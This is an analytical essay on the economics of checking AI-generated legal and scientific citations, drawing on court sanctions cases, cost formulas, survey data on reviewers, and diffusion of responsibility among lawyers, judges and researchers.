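Suppose checking a brief costs $300, roughly an hour of a lawyer's time, and opponents and judges catch half of all fabrications. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *d* and lawyers' rates vary widely.

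| Loss if caught (*L*) | Average loss per fabricated brief (*d* × *L*) | Checking pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $1,250 | 24% |
| $25,000 | $12,500 | 2.4% |

A lawyer who expects to lose $2,500 therefore saves money by not checking, unless about one brief in four contains a fabrication.

The value of *q* depends on the model and the number of citations. If each of 20 citations has the same independent chance *r* of being fabricated, then *q* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^20. If *r* is 11.4%, the rate for the best model in Naser's test without web search, *q* is 91% and checking is worthwhile at either penalty. If *r* is 1%, *q* is 18% and checking is worthwhile only at the higher penalty. If *r* is 0.1%, *q* is 2% and checking isn't worthwhile at either penalty.

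Better models therefore weaken the reason to check, which could increase the number of fabrications that reach a court. Suppose that *L* is $2,500 and an old model puts a fabrication into 30% of briefs. Every lawyer has a reason to check, and if the checks catch 95% of the bad briefs, 1.5% of all briefs still go out with a fabrication. A new model fabricates in only 5% of briefs, so checking no longer pays, and all of those bad briefs go out. Courts then receive more than three times as many bad briefs as before, although the new model produces one-sixth as many. Real lawyers wouldn't all stop checking at the same point, so the actual effect would be more gradual.

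The incentive to skip checking may be growing. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026 that AI errors now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. These take the lawyer longer to find than a non-existent case, and the opponent is more likely to miss them.

Few people make this calculation before filing. A lawyer who has never heard of invented cases puts *q* at zero, so no penalty is large enough to make checking worthwhile. Bonuses don't guarantee good judgement either, as Shaw and Nave's experiment showed. But the formula describes the incentives of someone who knows the risk and is short of time.

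### Costs that fall on other people

*L* includes only the submitter's losses, and the client may lose much more. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the court dismissed the plaintiffs' claims because of fabricated citations and other rule violations. Joanne Couvrette had sought $12 million, according to the ABA Journal. The case is an imperfect example, because her claims might have failed anyway and the judge cited evidence that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself.

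The opponent has to pay lawyers to search for cases that don't exist. In *Williams v. Honl USA* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals ordered one side's lawyers to pay the $8,044.25 that the other side had spent responding to their brief and to the court's questions about it. The court chose this sanction partly because it compensates the injured party. The sanction also gives lawyers more reason to check, because adding $8,044 to a $2,500 loss lowers the break-even *q* from 24% to 5.7%.

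Courts also lose time dealing with fake citations. The Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and factual misrepresentations in the briefs for *Whiting v. City of Athens*. A New York judge complained that invented cases had forced the court to survey the law on attorney misconduct instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The Oregon State Bar's general counsel made a similar complaint in OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026), and added that the opponent's extra work can raise legal fees.

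A fine can in principle compensate a court for its time, but the harm to later readers doesn't figure in the submitter's decision about whether to check. A doctor who relies on a paper with a fabricated reference may never learn of the error, and the paper's author may never hear from the doctor.

### From a warning to $110,204

Penalties for American lawyers vary widely. In July 2025 a federal court in Florida only warned a lawyer whose filing contained an invented case and two false quotations, according to Charlotin. 404 Media reported that a court in Hawaii fined a lawyer $100 for one invented case. The New York judge who complained about the lost time put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000, though fines have grown since then. The largest orders appear in UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* and Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026).

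| Case | Money | Other consequences | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robbins v. Martin Law Firm* (July 2025) | None | Warning | Charlotin |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026) | $2,500 | None listed | Vaquill |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* (early 2026) | $15,000 from each lawyer, plus over $30,000 in fees | Double costs, possible discipline | UIC Law Library |
| *Rivera v. Triad Properties* (March 2026) | Over $47,000 in fees | Three-month suspension from the district's courts | UIC Law Library |
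| *ByoPlanet v. Johansson* (July 2025) | $85,568 in fees | Four cases dismissed | Vaquill |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (December 2025 and March 2026) | $110,204 from two lawyers | Claims dismissed for good | Vaquill |

The penalty in *Couvrette* was still the largest American one in Charlotin's database in October 2026. Over about three months in early 2025, the plaintiffs filed three briefs with 15 non-existent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The other side pointed out the first two fake cases on April 4. Four weeks later the plaintiffs filed a brief with six more. Their lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, then submitted amended briefs that omitted the fake citations but kept the legal claims they had supported. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted "coverup".

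Clarke fined Brigandi $500 for each non-existent case and $1,000 for each fabricated quotation, a total of $15,500. He took these amounts from *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio*, which the Oregon Court of Appeals had decided nine days earlier. Another $94,704 went towards the defendants' legal fees. Brigandi owed 85% of it, and the plaintiffs' local lawyer, who had barely looked at the briefs, owed 15%. The federal rules did not let Clarke fine the clients, because they had a lawyer (Thiele, 2026, *Use of AI-hallucinated cases results in $100K in penalties*).

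Clarke added the fees because "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living", and a lawyer who knew the fine for a fake case might decide to risk it. The formula supports his reasoning, since a $500 fine is an average loss of only $250 if opponents and judges catch half of all fabrications. A $300 check would then cost more than it saved, even if the lawyer were certain the brief contained one fake case.

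The $110,204 is not a typical value of *L*. Clarke himself called the case "a notorious outlier". Brigandi had not paid his $15,500 by mid-June 2026; he says that he never used AI, and the plaintiffs have appealed. The Oregon Court of Appeals has also gone below its own rates. In March 2026 it ordered another lawyer to pay $10,000 instead of the $16,500 minimum under those rates, partly because the lawyer had explained the error in detail and set up new procedures.

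Rare large penalties raise the average loss, though. If nine lawyers in ten lose $2,500 and the tenth loses $100,000, the average loss is $12,250, and the break-even *q* for the $300 check falls to 4.9%. A lawyer who considers only the usual fine will check too little.

Some of the loss comes after the penalty. According to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), a Massachusetts judge refused in May 2026 to let T. Michael Morgan, a Florida lawyer, appear in a case because a Wyoming court had sanctioned him the year before over eight invented cases. The Hawaii lawyer told 404 Media that an opponent had brought up the $100 fine in court and that the news coverage "doesn't help with business".

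### What an apology is worth

The lawyer's loss also depends on how they respond once someone notices the error. In *After the Hallucination*, Adam Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases from Charlotin's database. (He is not the Steven Feldman of the *Flycatcher* case.) The seriousness of the original error mattered most, and nearly every highly consequential error led to a serious penalty. Serious penalties were also much more common when lawyers misled the court, blamed others or made further errors after the warning. They were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted the problem.

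This is a correlation, and lawyers with small errors may find it easier to confess. But judges have also attributed lighter sanctions to candor. In *Fletcher*, the court wrote that it would probably have imposed less than $2,500 if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), a Washington State Bar article about *Couvrette*, contrasts it with another Oregon case, in which a firm promptly acknowledged two fake citations, took steps to remedy the problem and was not sanctioned.

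However, leniency towards lawyers who admit their errors gives them less reason to check in the first place. If a lawyer who hides an error loses $25,000 and one who admits it loses $2,500, a lawyer who plans to be honest if caught faces the 24% threshold instead of the 2.4% one. Courts probably have to accept this, because without the lower penalty more lawyers would behave as Brigandi did. They can reduce the problem by making even honest lawyers pay the other side's fees.

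### Do sanctions deter?

In July 2025 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama decided that ordinary fines were not deterring false citations. The judge's *Sanctions Order* (2025) in *Johnson v. Dunn* concerns two motions containing five false citations that a partner at the law firm Butler Snow had got from ChatGPT. One of the motions asked permission to question a prisoner under oath. Both sides agreed that the prisoner would have to testify and disagreed only about when, so the lawyers had risked their reputations for very little gain.

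The judge wanted a sanction that would make such misuse "unprofitable". If fines and embarrassment worked, she wrote in a passage quoted by the Daily Journal's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track*, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She noted that fines have little effect when the client learns what happened and keeps the lawyer, as an Alabama government agency had done here. She imposed no fine, but publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

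Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, takes the opposite view. The paper argues that readers stop inspecting work when inspection costs more than they expect to gain from it. It says that penalties have kept checking worthwhile in law, and that lawyers now check AI-drafted briefs because "the cost of failing to check exceeds the cost of checking". Its evidence is that courts have punished lawyers, ordered them to certify their use of AI and made them take training, but it gives no figures for how many lawyers check. The break-even sums above also suggest that, for a lawyer with a good model and a small expected fine, failing to check often costs less than checking.

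The growth in cases doesn't settle the question either, because lawyers were using much more AI. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which a detector flagged about 1% of those from 2023 as AI-written and about 18% of those from 2026. Suppose sanctions had raised the share of AI users who check their work from 80% to 95%. The share who didn't check would have fallen by three-quarters, but with 18 times as many AI-drafted documents, the number of unchecked ones would still have grown 4.5-fold. Similarly, the fall in recorded cases during 2026 doesn't show that sanctions have started to work, since better models would also reduce the number of cases.

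Oregon may eventually offer a fairer test, because its Court of Appeals published set fines per fabrication in December 2025. The court has reported an increasing number of filings with fabricated authorities, but some of them may predate the set fines, since courts often rule on a brief months after the lawyer wrote it. The lawyer whose fine the court capped at $10,000, for example, had responded to the accusation before the amounts were published. A test would have to compare briefs written before and after that date, in Oregon and in a state without set fines.

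Until then, sanctions probably deter some lawyers who already know the risk, and others probably learn of it from the publicity. Neither effect is strong enough to stop the problem.

Fines probably work worst on people who can't pay them. *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) reports a Michigan case in which the judge accepted that a fine might be ineffective against plaintiffs too poor to pay the court's filing fee. She therefore asked what they spent on AI, and one reported about $20 a month for ChatGPT. In another case on the same legal blog (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), a court fined a pro se litigant $100 for each of 29 false citations and promised to double the amount the next time. The fine per citation was a fifth of what Oregon charges a lawyer for a fake case, but the $2,900 total can be a lot of money for someone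 without a lawyer.

### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, argues that lawyers who check AI output properly may gain very little from using AI. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) defines an AI tool's net value as the time and money it saves minus the cost of verifying its output. It argues that the more a tool speeds up the work, the more verification its output will need, so the net value is often negligible. Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

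Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of legal research that would normally take ten hours. A chatbot does it almost at once and cites 25 cases. The lawyer then has to confirm that each case exists and supports the point, which could easily take eight hours or more by the article's estimate.

Almost none of those hours go to existence checks. At the rough speeds estimated earlier, the 25 cases take:

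| Check | Time per case | Time for 25 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 15 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Identity | 1 minute | 25 minutes |
| Support | 10 to 30 minutes | 4 to 12½ hours |

So the paradox doesn't hold for existence and identity checks, which together take about half an hour out of the ten hours. It could hold for support checks, which might use up anywhere from less than half of the time saved to all of it.

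But a lawyer who researches without AI also has to read the cases. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a 2025 critique in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, points out that verification has always been the lawyer's job and that Yuvaraj offers no data on how long it takes. Suppose the ten hours consist of 3¾ hours of searching and 6¼ hours of reading, at 15 minutes a case. If the chatbot cuts the search to half an hour and the existence and identity checks add another half hour, the total is 7¼ hours, which saves more than a quarter of the time even though the lawyer still reads every case.

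Skipping the reading would save nine hours instead. That is the main temptation, and it existed before chatbots. According to the Slaw critique, many litigators don't read the cases they rely on and copy citations from old templates. A lawyer with more than 30 years in practice replied in the comments that he had never seen this. He also argued that invented cases create a new burden, because a lawyer using a textbook never has to look for a case that can't be found.

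He is right about the burden, but it is smaller for a submitter than for an auditor, who has to establish whether each missing item is fake. A lawyer who can't find a case can delete it. That is difficult only when the argument needs a case and nothing else supports it, which is important for the lawyer to know.

Yuvaraj's hypothesis looks strongest for errors of omission. Williams notes that if a model has missed an important precedent, nothing in its answer points to the gap, and the only way to find it is to redo the research. A lawyer who wants to be sure nothing is missing may therefore save no time. The paradox is no excuse for failing to check whether a cited case exists.

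### Opinion 512 and the case for checking less

According to Williams, the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512*, from July 2024, says that how much a lawyer should review AI output depends on the tool and the task, and that a lawyer may do less if earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". In the opinion's example, a lawyer wants AI summaries of many long contracts. If the lawyer tests the tool on a smaller set and finds the summaries accurate, reviewing the whole collection by hand may be unnecessary.

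This matches the formula, where a tool with a lower *q* justifies less checking. But the opinion is stricter about court filings. Vaquill quotes it as requiring lawyers to carefully review AI output used in court to make sure they aren't telling the court anything false.

An article in the National Law Review argues that the allowance for less review is too generous, because experience with a tool may change how a lawyer uses it but can never justify checking fewer citations, quotations or rulings. Williams objects instead that a lawyer cannot match review to risk without knowing how often a tool fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to notice, and that nobody has that evidence for legal work. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks are not available.

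A lawyer's own test would rarely fill the gap. Twenty correct results in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an error rate of up to 14%. For the earlier brief, with 20 citations, a $300 check and a $25,000 loss, skipping the check pays only if the tool fabricates fewer than about 0.12% of its citations. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 2,500 citations without a fabrication, and the lawyer would have to start again whenever the vendor changed the model.

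Opinion 512's approach of testing the tool makes sense for 500 contracts, which might take weeks to read. For citations, testing the tool would take the lawyer longer than looking up the cases.

### Deadlines, caseloads and fees

Lawyers who file fabrications often blame a lack of time. An Indiana lawyer in 404 Media's collection said a three-day deadline was the main reason for the errors in his brief, which a paralegal had drafted. Lawyers in Michigan were assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits before a midnight deadline when their internet connection failed. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) links demanding caseloads to lawyers' interest in AI tools.

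These explanations are self-serving, but deadlines do raise *c*. An hour of checking just before midnight costs more than the usual $300 if it means filing late. But searching for 20 cases takes only about five minutes, so time pressure explains a failure to read them much better than a failure to search for them. The Indiana lawyer had three days, but he may not have expected to find a problem.

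The incentive to skip the check also depends on who pays for it. A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge the client for checking, while one who works for a fixed fee, a share of the winnings or nothing bears the cost. Brigandi had agreed to represent Couvrette for free, and a Florida lawyer in 404 Media's list was handling an appeal without pay and had hired a paralegal at his own expense. Two examples aren't enough to conclude that unpaid lawyers check less, and nobody seems to have compared error rates by type of fee.

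In Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, the legal journalist Joe Patrice predicts that lawyers will start to bill by the item instead of by the hour, as AI shortens the hours they can charge for. The report adds that this could increase the pressure to accept a model's first draft. Hourly billing, by contrast, rewards slow work. Thomson Reuters criticises Opinion 512 for assuming that the time a task takes is the best measure of a reasonable fee. A fixed price that explicitly included checking the citations would avoid both problems, but a client can't easily see whether the lawyer has checked them.

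### Rewards for publishing more

Researchers usually face a much smaller penalty than lawyers. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had acted on only 1.6% of the papers with fabricated references. Suppose an author believes there is an even chance that a reference list contains a fake, and that checking it would take $50 worth of time. With *d* at 1.6%, checking pays only if the loss from being caught exceeds $6,250. A correction notice would cost most authors far less than that. The 1.6% may understate the long-run risk, since many of the papers were recent and publishers act slowly. Some conferences and arXiv have also since introduced their own penalties.

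The gain from skipping the check is also larger, because universities and funders count papers. Hiring committees will not notice an hour spent checking references, but a researcher who puts that hour into the next manuscript may add a line to a CV.

Cao's paper cites a surge in papers that look for a link between a single factor and a disease in NHANES, a large American health survey. These papers appeared at a steady rate for nearly a decade, then their number grew about 47-fold around the time that language models became widely available. A later study found hundreds of papers that tested the same pairs of factor and disease. These figures suggest that many authors respond to rewards for volume when writing takes little effort. They don't cover references, though, and such papers follow a template that would be easy to mass-produce even with careful citations.

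More papers also leave reviewers with less time for each one. Researchers already spent an estimated 100 million hours on peer review in 2020. In a report that Cao cites, at least 50 of 300 papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR for 2026 contained fabricated citations that three to five reviewers had missed. If the growing number of papers makes reviewers miss more, *d* falls further, and authors risk even less by not checking.

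## How each reader relies on someone else to have checked

One person's check protects everybody who reads the document afterwards, so each reader has some reason to leave the checking to someone else. LoDuca left it to Schwartz, peer reviewers leave it to authors, and judges leave it to the lawyers on both sides. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person feels less obliged to act when more people could. Readers can do this without being lazy, because rechecking a brief after a careful colleague has checked it is mostly a waste of time, but errors get through when the colleague has also assumed that someone else checked.

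### Why more readers can mean fewer checks

Three readers who each check half of the time, independently of each other, let through 12.5% of fabricated items. If each relaxes because the other two are there, and checks only 10% of the time, they let through 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A single reader who checks half of the time would let through only 50%, and it would take seven of the relaxed readers to do better than that.

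Game theorists study the reason for relaxing under the name of the *volunteer's dilemma*. Suppose a check costs whoever makes it $100 of time, and that if nobody checks, the fabrications cost each reader $400 on average. A lone reader will check. With *n* readers, a check makes a difference only if all the others skip it. If each skips with probability *s*, that happens with probability *s*^(*n* − 1). Readers who think only of their own costs settle at the point where checking and skipping are equally expensive:

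400 × *s*^(*n* − 1) = 100.

With three readers, *s* comes out at one half, which is the first example above. Other numbers of readers give:

| Readers | Chance that each one checks | Fabrications that get past everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

In this model, each extra reader makes the document slightly less safe, up to a limit of 25%. But real readers don't all have the same amount to lose. A peer reviewer loses almost nothing when a fake reference gets into print, so a purely selfish reviewer would never check. That does little harm unless the author is counting on the reviewer to check.

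The evidence on team size goes against the model. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found more fabricated references in papers with one or a few authors than in papers from larger teams, and most of the known American court cases involve solo lawyers or small firms. Neither comparison isolates the effect of team size, but extra colleagues seem to help on balance, perhaps because one of them knows the literature. Diffusion of responsibility probably still reduces how much each one helps.

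### What researchers say they check

The survey by Xu and colleagues is the best evidence on who expects whom to check references. They recruited researchers through social media and by emailing 300 authors and committee members of leading AI and security conferences, and kept 94 of the 97 responses. Thirty of the 94 answered the questions for peer reviewers.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Have you ever copied a BibTeX entry from the internet without checking it? | Often 13.8%, rarely 27.7%, never 58.5% |
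| Do you check the reference list when you review a paper? | Carefully 23.3%, by skimming 60.0%, no 16.7% |
| Have you clicked on a DOI in a submission to see whether the paper exists? | Frequently 6.7%, occasionally 43.3%, rarely 30.0%, never 20.0% |
| Have you ever suspected a fake reference in a submission? | Yes 20.0%, no 80.0% |
| Who is mainly responsible for checking that references are genuine? | Authors 91.5%, reviewers 3.2%, others the rest |
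| Is peer review effective at catching errors in references? | Very 2.1%, somewhat 23.4%, not very 66.0%, ineffective 8.5% |

The 41.5% who copied entries unchecked are the first two groups in the top row, and two-thirds of them said they did it rarely. The 76.7% of reviewers who don't check thoroughly either skim or don't look. With only 30 reviewers, the true share could be between about 59% and 88%.

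Of the 30 reviewers who do look at the reference list, 28 said they look for important work missing from it, and only 10 said they check whether the cited papers exist. A reviewer can therefore spend a long time looking for omissions and still miss a fake citation.

These answers suggest that reviewers rely on authors to check references more than authors rely on reviewers. Nearly all respondents said authors were responsible for checking, and three-quarters thought peer review was poor at catching such errors. Authors in turn rely on databases. Of those who answered, 72.6% said their main source for a reference's details was the "Cite" button in Google Scholar.

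Many readers who find a fake reference in a published paper also leave it for others to deal with, so later readers have to discover it again. When Xu and colleagues asked people what they do about a suspicious or clearly fake reference in print, the most common answer, from 40 people, was to verify it privately and take no action. Another eight said they would ignore it. Together, these answers made up 44% of the total.

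Xu and colleagues suspect that survey respondents exaggerated their diligence, since 86.7% of AI users said they would look up even a perfect-looking reference from an AI tool. Before the analysis, they excluded the three people who contradicted themselves most clearly, by saying both that they often copied entries unchecked and that they verified every field.

The sample is small, and 14 of the 94 had not yet published a peer-reviewed paper. It is stronger evidence that reviewers rarely look up references than it is for any exact percentage.

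### One wrong title in 16 papers

In 2020 a conference published "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Xu and colleagues found 16 later papers, at three leading AI conferences, that cite it as "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". Google Scholar counts 220 citations under the wrong title. Apparently nobody along the way compared the wrong title with the paper's first page.

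The error may have come from OpenReview, the website that hosts the conference's papers, because its "cite" button returns the wrong title. If so, the 16 teams made the same mistake because they all trusted that button, and they did not need to copy from each other. Finding the title in two papers would then not confirm it, just as getting the same answer from two chatbots trained on the same text would not confirm the answer.

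Some errors pass from paper to paper. Xu and colleagues found that a paper at a top conference gave the wrong details for a source and that later papers copied them. They also found a reference to a 2018 article on detecting malicious circuits in computer chips that exists only as a citation record in Google Scholar. A regular group of researchers cites it, but the volume and page don't match anything the journal printed. Xu and colleagues suspect that it refers to an internal or restricted paper.

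Google Scholar creates records for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a fabricated reference can get its own record if enough people copy it. Someone checking whether the work exists will then find its title in a search, and has to follow the record to an actual text to rule out a fake.

Long before chatbots, the physicists Simkin and Roychowdhury used repeated misprints to estimate that authors had copied 70% to 90% of citations without reading the cited work. Two people who each mistype a page number will rarely make the same mistake, so a misprint that recurs has probably spread by copying. If 100 misprinted citations contain only 20 different misprints, about 80 of them are copies.

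The weak step is inferring that someone who copied an entry hadn't read the paper. Anyone who used OpenReview's button could open the paper from the same page and may well have read it, yet the method would count them among the copiers. Most authors in the survey take their details from a button whether or not they have read the work. Self-reported figures are lower. Of the AI users, 17.3% admitted citing an AI-suggested paper without reading the full text, and 45% of the respondents who answered a similar question said they would cite a paper from its title or abstract if they couldn't get the rest.

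The misprints are therefore good evidence that authors copy entries, but weaker evidence that they don't read the sources. An author who copies a fabricated reference, however, can't have read the source, and would have discovered that it didn't exist by trying to open it.

### Five signatures on two briefs

A patent case in Kansas shows the same reliance among lawyers. In July 2025, lawyers for Lexos Media, which was suing the retailer Overstock, filed two briefs. One contained eleven defective uses of case law, including invented quotations and a non-existent case, and the other shared some of these errors. The US District Court for the District of Kansas found in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026) that five lawyers had signed both briefs and none of them had checked the citations.

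| Lawyer | What he did before signing |
|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth, co-counsel | Wrote the worse brief and part of the other, using ChatGPT to find cases |
| Michael Doell, junior lawyer | Wrote other sections; added exhibit numbers and suggested typographical fixes to Seth's draft |
| Christopher Joe, lead lawyer | Did not look at either brief |
| Kenneth Kula, senior lawyer | Did not look at either brief; was abroad on holiday when they were filed |
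| David Cooper, local counsel | Read both on the day they were due |

Each had a reason to think that checking the citations was someone else's job. Joe and Kula's firm had banned its own lawyers from using AI, and they saw no reason to think that Seth, who worked elsewhere, had used it. Doell was not expected to second-guess a man with 30 years of experience. Cooper relied on Seth and Doell. Seth said he had meant to check the cases before filing but didn't, either because he was distracted by illness in his family or because he thought he had already checked them.

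Cooper's account also shows how much checking depends on suspicion. He had noticed an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, found the case and corrected it. This time, he told the court, none of the quotations or citations "drew [his] attention". One citation was to *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, whose case number belonged to a Social Security appeal that the same judge had handled.

The court held that a lawyer who signs a brief cannot hand the duty of inquiry to another lawyer. It was particularly concerned about local counsel, because lawyers from outside the state cannot file directly in that court and a local lawyer's signature gives their work "a presumption of legitimacy". The judge could reasonably have assumed that each of the five lawyers who signed had made their own inquiry. Seth had to pay $5,000, and Joe and Kula had to pay $3,000 each for signing briefs they had not read.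 Only Doell escaped further sanction, as the judge thought Doell's superiors had put him in an untenable position.

Courts disagree on how much to expect of local counsel. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The local lawyer, who was not fined, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

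His candor may explain the leniency. Late delivery alone is a poor excuse, because accepting it would reward local lawyers for receiving drafts as late as possible. A lawyer who gets a brief on the afternoon it is due also has time to check whether the cases exist, though not to read them all.

### Blaming the assistant

Lawyers caught filing AI errors often say someone else wrote the text. In September 2025, 404 Media reviewed dozens of cases in which lawyers explained themselves to a court, and concluded that they most often blamed their assistants. It did not publish a count, but in at least seven of the 18 accounts it printed, the lawyer who signed the filing said another person had supplied the draft or the citations. These people included paralegals, law clerks and a lawyer hired by the day.

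An Arizona lawyer said of the brief's writer, "we relied on her professionalism and prior performance". A New York lawyer whose husband had recently died reviewed a draft from a clerk who had done the research on Google, but she did not check its citations. A Texas lawyer read his law clerk's draft right away but did not examine the cases.

All of these lawyers wanted leniency, and their stories may be incomplete or untrue. The Louisiana lawyer who first blamed Westlaw had to change her story under oath. But the claim that an assistant wrote the draft is more believable than the claims some of them also made about malware and failing computers, because a lawyer who blames an assistant has to admit signing the draft without checking it.

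The accounts can't show that delegation causes the errors. Lawyers have always signed work by juniors, and those who open the cited cases don't end up explaining themselves to a judge, so they don't appear in these accounts. The Texas lawyer's remedy is sensible either way. His staff must now give him a printout of every case they cite, with the relevant passage marked. This cuts the time he needs to check that a case supports the point it is cited for from perhaps 20 minutes to one or two, and it makes an invented case hard to hide.

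### The other side's lawyers

Opposing lawyers should be the most reliable checkers, since exposing a fake case helps them win. Avianca's lawyers found the fake cases in *Mata* within two weeks, and Overstock's lawyers listed the errors in a table. But a lawyer with a strong answer on the facts may not check the other side's precedents.

The respondents in *Noland* answered a brief with 21 fabricated case quotations out of 23, and apparently didn't notice them until the court pointed them out. They probably opened few of the cited cases. The court thought the appeal frivolous but refused to award them legal fees, partly because they had not reported the fabrications, according to the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*.

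A federal judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight passages in a motion by the company IBSpot.com that misquoted cases, misstated them or relied on courts whose rulings did not apply. Before acting, the judge waited to see whether the other side's reply would also contain false citations. The reply contained none, but it flagged only one of the eight passages. The opposing lawyers may have noticed more and mentioned only the one that mattered to their argument. The judge ordered one of IBSpot's two lawyers to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

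Some judges now say that checking an opponent's citations is a duty. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (November 2025), a Minnesota trial court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up the cases his opponent cited, which did not exist. The court wrote that courts "should not be left as the last line of defense" and that answering an argument includes a basic check of the cases cited for it. It did not punish the lawyer, because he had not cited any fake cases himself. The ABA Journal reports similar criticism from a federal court in Mississippi and from the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago.

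Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls sanctions for lawyers who miss an opponent's fake citations "somewhat of a slippery slope". The rules against false statements cover what a lawyer signs, and these lawyers have signed nothing false. This is a good argument against fines, but a weaker one against withholding a reward, as the *Noland* court did. Checking that the citations in the other side's brief exist takes minutes, and a client paying for a reply can fairly expect that check to be included.

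Requiring opponents to look for fabrications could make submitters even less careful, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The effect is probably small, because the person who files a fake case still has far more to lose than the person who misses it. The larger weakness is that many opponents have no lawyer or no Westlaw subscription, so a court that relies on them will catch fabrications least reliably when the two sides are most unequal.

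### When the judge signs it

A fabricated case does the most damage when it gets into the ruling. This can happen even if the judge never uses a chatbot, because judges often ask one side to draft a proposed order and then sign it, with or without changes. The judge then relies on a draft by someone who wants a particular result.

Hannah Payne is serving life plus 13 years in Georgia for murder and other crimes. On September 12, 2025, the trial court denied her request for a new trial in an order that Deborah Leslie, the prosecutor assigned to the case, had largely prepared. Leslie had used AI to draft her briefs and the proposed order, and had not verified the citations. Justice Land wrote for the Georgia Supreme Court in *Payne v. State* (2026) that at least nine citations in the order either did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for.

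Leslie's draft was 37 pages long, and the final order the trial judge signed was 33, according to Law & Crime. The shorter length suggests that somebody edited the text, as Howe did for six hours in *Farris*, and left the false citations in it.

At the hearing in March 2026, the justices questioned Leslie about the cited cases. She said she did not believe they had been in her version of the order, which she said "was revised". The justices pointed out that the same cases appeared in her earlier brief. Nine days later she admitted using AI and listed twelve more citations in her trial-court briefs that did not support her arguments. She also withdrew nine authorities from her Supreme Court brief, so she had kept making unsupported citations after the trial court's ruling.

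On May 5, almost eight months after the trial court issued the order, the Supreme Court threw it out. It told the trial court to write a new one without help from either side, and barred Leslie from practising before the Supreme Court for six months. It did not decide whether Payne should have a new trial, so the false citations have delayed the result, but there is no sign yet that they changed it. Since then, judges in Cherokee County, also near Atlanta, have begun to require lawyers to disclose AI use in their filings, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026).

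Leslie, her office, Payne's lawyers and the trial judge could all have found the fabrications. The majority reprimanded both Leslie and her office. Two justices dissented from reprimanding the office, arguing that an elected district attorney "must be able to trust and rely upon her staff". They are right in the sense that she can't personally look up every case her prosecutors cite. But her office could have made one named person responsible for checking each filing, as in the one-reader row of the table above. The district attorney has since promised a policy on AI.

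An appeal doesn't always undo the error. Joan Pablo Torres Campos sued his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz, for shared custody of their dog. Munoz's lawyer refused in a letter that cited two fake cases. Torres's lawyer replied without noticing that the cases were fake, then drafted a proposed order that cited them as real, and the trial court adopted the order.

Torres appealed, arguing that the court had relied on cases that did not exist. In March 2026 a California appeals court agreed that this was an error but rejected his claim because his own lawyer had put the cases into the order without checking them, the ABA Journal reports. Torres had depended on both lawyers and the trial judge, any of whom could have looked the cases up in under a minute.

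### From review articles to treatment guidelines

Medicine has longer chains of reliance. A doctor follows a guideline, the panel that wrote it relies on review articles, and the people who wrote those reviews may have relied on a chatbot. The *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues found a 57% higher rate of fabricated references in review articles than in other papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Reviews tend to have long reference lists, which would explain part of the difference if the rate is per paper.

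The audit counted references in papers but did not trace them into guidelines, so it shows a risk to patients but not that any were harmed. A guideline panel that copies a sentence and its reference from a review would not notice that the cited study was fabricated. It would soon find out if it looked for the original study, because there would be no patients or results to copy into a table.

Reviewers and editors at one surgical journal let through eleven papers that shared two authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. Payne's appeal gave a second court a reason to read the order closely, but a published review goes through no such step. When the audit ended, publishers had acted on very few of the affected papers.

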